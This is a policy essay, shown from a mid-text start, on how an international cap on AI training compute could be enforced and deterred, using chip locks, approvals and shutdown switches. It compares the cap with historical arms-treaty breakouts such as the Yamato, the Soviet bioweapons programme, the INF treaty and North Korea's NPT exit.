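| Control | Effect on a run with declared chips | Effect on a run with hidden chips | Danger for the injured state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Other parties see the run | None directly | Few technical obstacles to a restart |
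| Rules built into chips | Chips refuse until the violator finds a way around the rules | None on older chips without rules | Its own chips may stay locked |
| Approvals that expire | Run stops after the last approval expires | Missing chips stop too, if they need approval | The violator may refuse to approve its chips |
| Mutual shutdown switches | Other side can stop the run immediately | None | The violator may shut down its data centres first |
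| Data centres in third countries | Host can cut off the violator | None | The host may refuse to let it restart |

Mutual switches work best against an open breakout and worst against a secret one. A state with a large hidden cluster could begin its breakout by permanently shutting down its rival's declared data centres. The treaty would then allow the rival to restart, but the rival would have few chips left. Parties that can't rule out a large hidden cluster should therefore be very reluctant to install these switches.

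Expiring approvals take longer to stop a run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest rules might require monthly renewal. A violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents that had found a way to exceed the cap could do about a fifth of the estimated computation used to train Grok 4 before its approval ran out. Expiring approvals are most useful against chips that a state claims to have lost. If those chips had been built to stop working without a current approval, the other parties could refuse to approve them, which would make them useless in a secret data centre.

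Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had bypassed the locks on its own chips could also increase its advantage by refusing to sign approvals until everyone else's chips stopped. One remedy is to let any single party extend the existing rules. But after all parties had agreed on stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but with only three signatories, two could withhold approval until the third met their demands.

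A lock would deter violations best if it opened for the other parties once most of them certified a breach, without the violator's consent. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar system in which a supermajority can change the rules. They expect major states to want a veto, because a hostile majority could slow down their chips or force them to share technology. Major states are therefore likely to resist the arrangement that would best preserve their threat to restart.

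### What can a state outside the cap add?

An uncommitted state has made no promise to stop training, so a violator can't assume that everyone else has stopped. However, few such states could respond by scaling up, because only a state nearly as strong as the leading parties could out-train a violator in time. Gan gives a formula for how long a follower that copies nothing from the leader would take to catch up. An uncommitted state that had a tenth of the leader's computing power, was two years behind, and doubled its chips every six months would need about 21 months to reach the leader's frozen level. With one hundredth of the computing power, it would need about 37 months. Both are longer than the 12-month response window, and a violator would keep advancing in the meantime.

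Over several years, though, the same state could become a serious rival to parties that kept their promise. Finke's withdrawal clause responds to this danger. An outsider that is too weak to stop a breakout this year may still give the parties a reason to abandon the cap three years from now.

In the short term, the outsider would mainly contribute by obstructing the violator, for example by shutting down a data centre that the violator rents or refusing to sell it chips. A cap on other states doesn't reduce the outsider's power to do this, but chip locks might. If the only advanced chips for sale had locks that the parties controlled, an outsider that bought them would be bound in practice without having signed the agreement. A violator with a veto could threaten to block the approvals those chips need to keep working, which would give the outsider a strong reason to stay neutral.

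Moving data centres to third countries could have the opposite effect. The host would control data centres that the violator needed immediately, which might make an otherwise unimportant state a significant deterrent. The host would also become the first country a violator tried to bribe or threaten.

### An example with three states

A constructed example shows how these effects combine. One party considers a breakout, and a compliant party and an uncommitted state might each respond. A response is effective if it turns the breakout into a contested race before the breakout succeeds. With Gan's payoffs, deterring the violator requires about a 32% chance of an effective response. All the other probabilities are invented.

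If the party answers effectively with probability a and the uncommitted state with probability b, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one effective answer is

$$p = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

The value of attempting a breakout is then 3.2 − 2.2p, compared with 2.5 for staying under the cap.

| Situation | Complying party | Uncommitted state | At least one answer | Value of a breakout | Deterred? |
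|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 25% | 15% | 36% | 2.40 | Yes |
| Chip locks slow the party's restart | 10% | 15% | 23.5% | 2.68 | No |
| Better monitoring, no locks | 30% | 15% | 40.5% | 2.31 | Yes |
| Better monitoring, uncommitted state stands aside | 30% | 0% | 30% | 2.54 | No |

In the starting position, the party and the outsider can deter the violator together, but neither could do so alone. The party contributes more to deterrence than the outsider, even though it has accepted the cap. So a legal promise to stop training doesn't by itself make a breakout worthwhile, as long as the party can restart training quickly.

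The locks change the outcome even though the treaty obligations stay the same. The worry is strongest here because the violator has escaped the limits while the other party is still materially bound. The failure in the last row is narrow because breakout is worth 2.54, only 0.04 more than restraint.

The uncommitted state matters more when the party is less likely to respond effectively. For the combined chance of an effective response to reach the 32% needed to deter, the uncommitted state's own chance must be about 9% in the starting position, about 24% when the party's chips are locked, and 3% with better monitoring. If hosting the violator's data centres raised the uncommitted state's chance from 15% to 25%, the combined chance with locks would be 32.5%, just enough to deter.

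The second row somewhat understates how well locks deter violations, because it leaves out the chance that they stop the violator. If they do so with probability f, and a failed attempt is as bad for the violator as a contested race, deterrence requires f to be at least 11%. A good lock on declared chips might easily achieve this, but a lock does nothing against a hidden cluster of old chips. Negotiators would have to estimate how much a lock hinders a violator and how much it delays everyone else, and there is no published evidence for either number.

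### When the answers are not independent

The formula treats the two states' responses as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Both states may depend on the same inspectors or intelligence, so if those fail, neither state acts. Suppose they have a 40% chance of discovering the breakout in time, and that after a discovery the party responds effectively 62.5% of the time and the uncommitted state 37.5%. Their separate chances of responding effectively are still 25% and 15%, but the chance of at least one effective response falls from 36% to about 31%, slightly too low to deter the violator.

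Politics can link the answers too. An outsider may be willing to defy a violator only if a great power has already restarted and can protect it. If the outsider never acts alone, its 15% chance of acting adds nothing to the party's 25%. Chip locks would then weaken deterrence in two ways, because they make the party less likely to restart and give an outsider that expects the party to remain locked less reason to side with it. If the locks cut the party's chance to 10% and the outsider's fell to 5% as a result, the total would be only 14.5%.

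An outsider might also act precisely when the party can't, perhaps because it sees that nobody else will. If the two never both responded, their chances of responding would add up to 40%. An outsider that was free-riding, by contrast, would do less because the party's monitoring had improved. In the example, that would be harmless as long as the outsider still had about a 3% chance of responding, but not if it stopped responding altogether.

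The two states can also help each other in ways that the formula doesn't include. An outsider might be unable to stop a breakout but able to delay it long enough for the party to respond. In Gan's example, monitoring that has a 32% chance of finding a breakout within 12 months has a 38% chance of finding it within 15. An embargo that cut off a follower's supply of new chips from the first day would delay the breakout by about three months. But outsiders can't impose an embargo in response to a breakout that nobody has found, so they would have to restrict the supply beforehand.

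## What happened when states broke or left earlier arms agreements?

History can't provide real probabilities for the three-state example. But governments have broken or left arms agreements, and the records show how their rivals found out, how long that took, who responded, and whether the agreement had weakened the response. The four cases below are all failures, chosen because they are well documented. They show what can happen but not how often, because they leave out treaties that everyone kept.

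### The naval limits of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could barely afford. The treaty they signed with France and Italy allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties also stopped laying down battleships for ten years.

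The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its signatories to make their surplus battleships unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. The three main naval powers also froze their fortifications and bases across much of the Pacific, which left American-held Guam and the Philippines poorly defended. The treaty had no inspectors. Each government reported the dates and dimensions of its new ships, and its rivals relied on naval attachés and spies for other information.

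Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller share because the treaty would shrink the American fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Many of his officers continued to resent the ratio, and *Lying to Ourselves*, a military history from the Marine Corps University, describes a "fleet faction" under Admiral Katō Kanji that bitterly opposed the whole system. A second treaty in 1930 extended the halt for the three main powers to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

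On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Tokyo wanted to abolish the treaty's naval ratios and that the other powers had refused its request to give notice jointly. He added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy, although its designers were already starting work on the largest battleships ever built.

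The United States responded mildly at first. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret and conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He told US diplomats in London that he planned no reply beyond this statement and a formal acknowledgement.

### An answer agreed in advance

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in London that March without Japan. The treaty kept limits on the size of individual ships and required each party to give the others four months' notice before laying a keel. The limits on total tonnage lapsed because only the British and Americans would renew them, according to Senate testimony in the online archive ibiblio.

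The negotiators expected that states outside the treaty might ignore these limits, so they added escalator clauses. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any signatory of the 1922 treaty failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Under Article 25, if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship above the limits, any party could exceed them as far as its security required. That party first had to notify the others, give its reasons, consult them and wait three months.

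The 1930 treaty's escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits, had already led to a small, orderly response. When Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep five old cruisers, Japan told Washington it would keep one of its own, of 3,120 tons.

The gun clause also worked as planned. Japan refused the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, according to a list of Tokyo war crimes trial exhibits at Cultural Japan, and the limit rose. Britain could then lawfully fit larger guns, but the change came too late for its new battleships. It had already ordered 14-inch guns for them because waiting for Japan's answer would have delayed the ships. The Americans were building later and had time to switch their first new class to 16-inch guns, though not to thicken its armour to match.

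Invoking Article 25 depended on evidence, and there was little of it. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) reported in December 1936 that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build battleships of 50,000 tons. Grew's British colleague had heard that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Japan laid down the battleship Yamato on 4 November 1937. Three months later, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan what it was building. Their note, quoted by ibiblio, warned that without explicit assurances they would have to treat the reports of oversized ships as true.

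Japan refused to answer. Article 25 required evidence of a ship above the limits. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted privately on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one, but he believed that Japan's refusal itself affected American security.

In its formal notice, reported in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain argued that since Japan would not deny the reports, it had to regard them as substantially correct. Japan explained that a country with a weaker navy could not do without secrecy. Japan's Domei news agency added that Japan would be compelled to build bigger ships if the Americans did, although the battleship Yamato had already been under construction for almost five months.

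The parties agreed a new limit on 30 June 1938. It was 45,000 tons, according to Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Britain had wanted a lower limit and promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. The UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Germany signed a similar protocol the same day and Italy joined in December. The escalator therefore let the parties respond to Japan without abandoning their limits on each other.

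The parties didn't know what Japan was building when they responded. The Yamato displaced 65,027 tons without fuel and carried 18-inch guns, according to a database entry by Chen, which put it 20,000 tons above even the new limit. A wartime American article, *The truth about Japan's "mystery ships"*, still gave a guess of about 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns. According to an account reproduced by NavWeaps, the Americans got a good estimate of the ship's size in early 1944, more than six years after Japan began building it. If Article 25 had required proof, the parties could not lawfully have responded before the war.

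### How quickly did Britain and the United States rebuild?

The two years' notice helped because governments could design ships and order guns before they were allowed to start construction. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits expired.

| Class | Ships completed | Nominal size of each | First keel | First ship in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King George V (Britain) | 5 | 35,000 tons | January 1937 | Late 1940 |
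| North Carolina (US) | 2 | 35,000 tons | October 1937 | April 1941 |
| Yamato (Japan) | 2 | 65,000 tons | November 1937 | December 1941 |
| South Dakota (US) | 4 | 35,000 tons | July 1939 | March 1942 |
| Iowa (US) | 4 | 45,000 tons | June 1940 | February 1943 |

Britain and the United States had new battleships in service before Japan did. The ships that used the 45,000-ton limit entered service over a year after the Yamato. Britain began building 40,000-ton ships in 1939 but abandoned them during the war.

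Congress expanded the US Navy in stages. In 1934 it authorised building up to the treaty limits, which the navy had never reached. In May 1938 it authorised another 105,000 tons of battleships and 40,000 tons of aircraft carriers. Only in July 1940, after the fall of France, did it authorise the largest expansion, another 1,325,000 tons of warships, which was two and a half times the total American battleship allowance of 1922.

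Because of this expansion, Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Some of them concluded that if war was coming, Japan should fight it soon. A restart that will overwhelm a violator, but only after several years, can give the violator a reason to attack first, and the models of restarts leave this out.

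### Did the treaties leave the democracies weaker in 1941?

Historians disagree about the interwar naval treaties. Robert Kaufman argues in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) that they encouraged the democracies to neglect their defences. Considerable evidence supports this. Neither Britain nor the United States laid down a battleship between the end of 1922 and 1937, and the firms that made armour and heavy guns shrank or closed. In 1938 the British Admiralty had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. In December 1941 Japan had ten battleships and ten aircraft carriers, while the US Pacific Fleet had nine battleships and three carriers, and no fortified base west of Hawaii that could support it in a long campaign.

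The opposite view is that the democracies would have neglected their navies anyway. Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaties allowed, and the British Treasury was no more willing to spend. The U.S. State Department declined to renew the fortification freeze without better reasons, and it expired at the end of 1936. Yet in 1939 the House of Representatives refused to fund improvements to the harbour at Guam. John Kuehn argues in *Agents of Innovation* (2008) that the limits even helped the U.S. Navy. Without bases in the western Pacific, its planners had to think about carriers, longer-range ships and floating dry docks, which they later needed.

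The treaties probably hurt Britain's ability to respond, because a lost armour industry takes years to rebuild. The case that they hurt the United States is weaker, because its main advantage was its economy, which no treaty limited. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a thesis on American intelligence before the war, finds that analysts were poor judges of Japan's weapons and tactics but good judges of its industrial weakness. It argues that their judgment of Japan's industry mattered more, because the Americans planned for a long war.

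AI laboratories could lose expertise during a long cap on training, as armour makers did during the naval holiday. Chips can be stored, but the people who know how to run 100,000 of them at once would find other work.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection body. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

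The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, along with Britain and the United States. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that concealed much of a new weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, often in institutes that also did legitimate medical work.

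The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute continued. More than ten years after the leak, in October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme from inside. As Finke notes, Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation; he did so in 1992, as president of Russia.

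Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme, partly because they didn't want to wreck other negotiations or weaken him at home. They exchanged laboratory visits with the Soviet Union and later Russia, but the visits petered out in the 1990s before outsiders had seen Russia's main military sites. The United States still accuses Russia of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention.

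The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme. Richard Nixon had ended it in 1969, before the convention existed, because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The convention therefore ruled out a response that Washington no longer wanted. However, it may have made the violation easier to hide, because suspicion could look like hostility towards a successful treaty.

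Fear also played a part in the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their abandoned facilities in late 1991. He had no earlier chance to look under the convention. Soviet leaders never tried to leave the convention, although it allows withdrawal on three months' notice. Staying in had no disadvantage for them as long as nobody could prove the violation.

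### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

The later dispute centred on a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had disguised it. The treaty allowed states to use a fixed launcher on land to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop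 a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A state could use a training cap's exceptions in a similar way, by combining licensed runs into a model that no single licence would have allowed.

American officials dated the first Russian missile tests suspected of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to about 2008. They raised the issue with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and said that American missile defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The Americans kept most of their evidence secret to protect its sources, so some allies were hard to convince. NATO as a whole did not declare Russia in violation until December 2018. The United States suspended its obligations two months later and left the treaty on 2 August 2019, after the required six months' notice.

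The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, citing Russian violations, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. It could move quickly because the treaty had never prohibited research and the missile was a version of one the navy already used. An operational system took longer, and the army first sent one abroad in 2024. The treaty had therefore weakened the American response in one type of weapon, but similar missiles on ships and aircraft had covered most of the gap throughout.

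The United States left the treaty partly because Russia had violated it and partly because China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant for much the same kind of danger.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit regular inspectors until 1992. Within months, chemical traces showed the inspectors that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993.

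In North Korea's case, the other parties had good evidence and a long time to respond, but they found no response that worked. The case illustrates Iklé's question about what follows detection. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, so it negotiated instead. North Korea had already suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it took effect, and it now froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors.

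The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would be out of the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. Finke points out that many states, including the United States, do not recognise this withdrawal. Their position made no practical difference, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

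South Korea and Japan had the most to fear, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred them from building nuclear weapons of their own. They could have withdrawn from it too, but chose to rely on American protection. The treaty weakened their response less than it might have, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and one of those states, the United States, was their ally. Under a training cap that binds every leading AI power, no ally would have an unrestricted AI programme with which to protect others.

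### What carries over to a training cap

Each delay in the table runs from the approximate start of the forbidden or feared activity, except the Soviet one, which runs from the convention's entry into force in 1975.

| Case | Until others challenged it | Until proof or admission | Until others had a comparable weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamato | 3 months | 6 years | 5 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 5 years | 17 years | They never rebuilt one |
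| Russian cruise missile | 5 years | Russia still denies it | 11 years to a first test |
| North Korean plutonium | About 3 years | About 17 years, with the first test | The neighbours never built one |

None of these delays would be short enough for a training cap. Even the fastest response, the new battleship limit of June 1938, came about 16% of the way through the Yamato's construction. To act equally early, the parties to a cap would have to respond within five days of the start of a 29-day run on 1,000 H100s, and within about three weeks of the start of a five-month run on 100,000. The escalator clause's three-month wait would outlast the first run and take up more than half of the second.

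The principle behind the clause is more useful than its timetable. It specified the response in advance, let each party act without the violator's consent, and kept the remaining limits in force. Under Britain's reading, a refusal to answer questions was sufficient evidence. A cap could copy this by letting the other parties resume training up to a higher limit if a state refused an inspection. Some restarts would be mistaken, because honest governments have secrets too, but they would be much easier to undo than a mistaken missile strike.

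Large data centres, like shipyards, are hard to hide, but the work inside them is closer to the Soviet case. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which rivals can recognise from outside, with fermenters, which might be making beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places computing clusters between the two because the same machines can serve customers, scientists and armies.

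The naval comparison is weakest on the product itself, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to other buildings or countries within hours. Destroying the data centre where it was trained would not bring it back under control. The Yamato, by contrast, was of no use to Japan until it was finished in December 1941, and American aircraft sank it in April 1945. The parties to the naval treaties therefore had years in which even a late response to a ship could be effective. Daley regards detection after a model has been trained and copied as too late to serve as a warning, though it still tells other states what happened.
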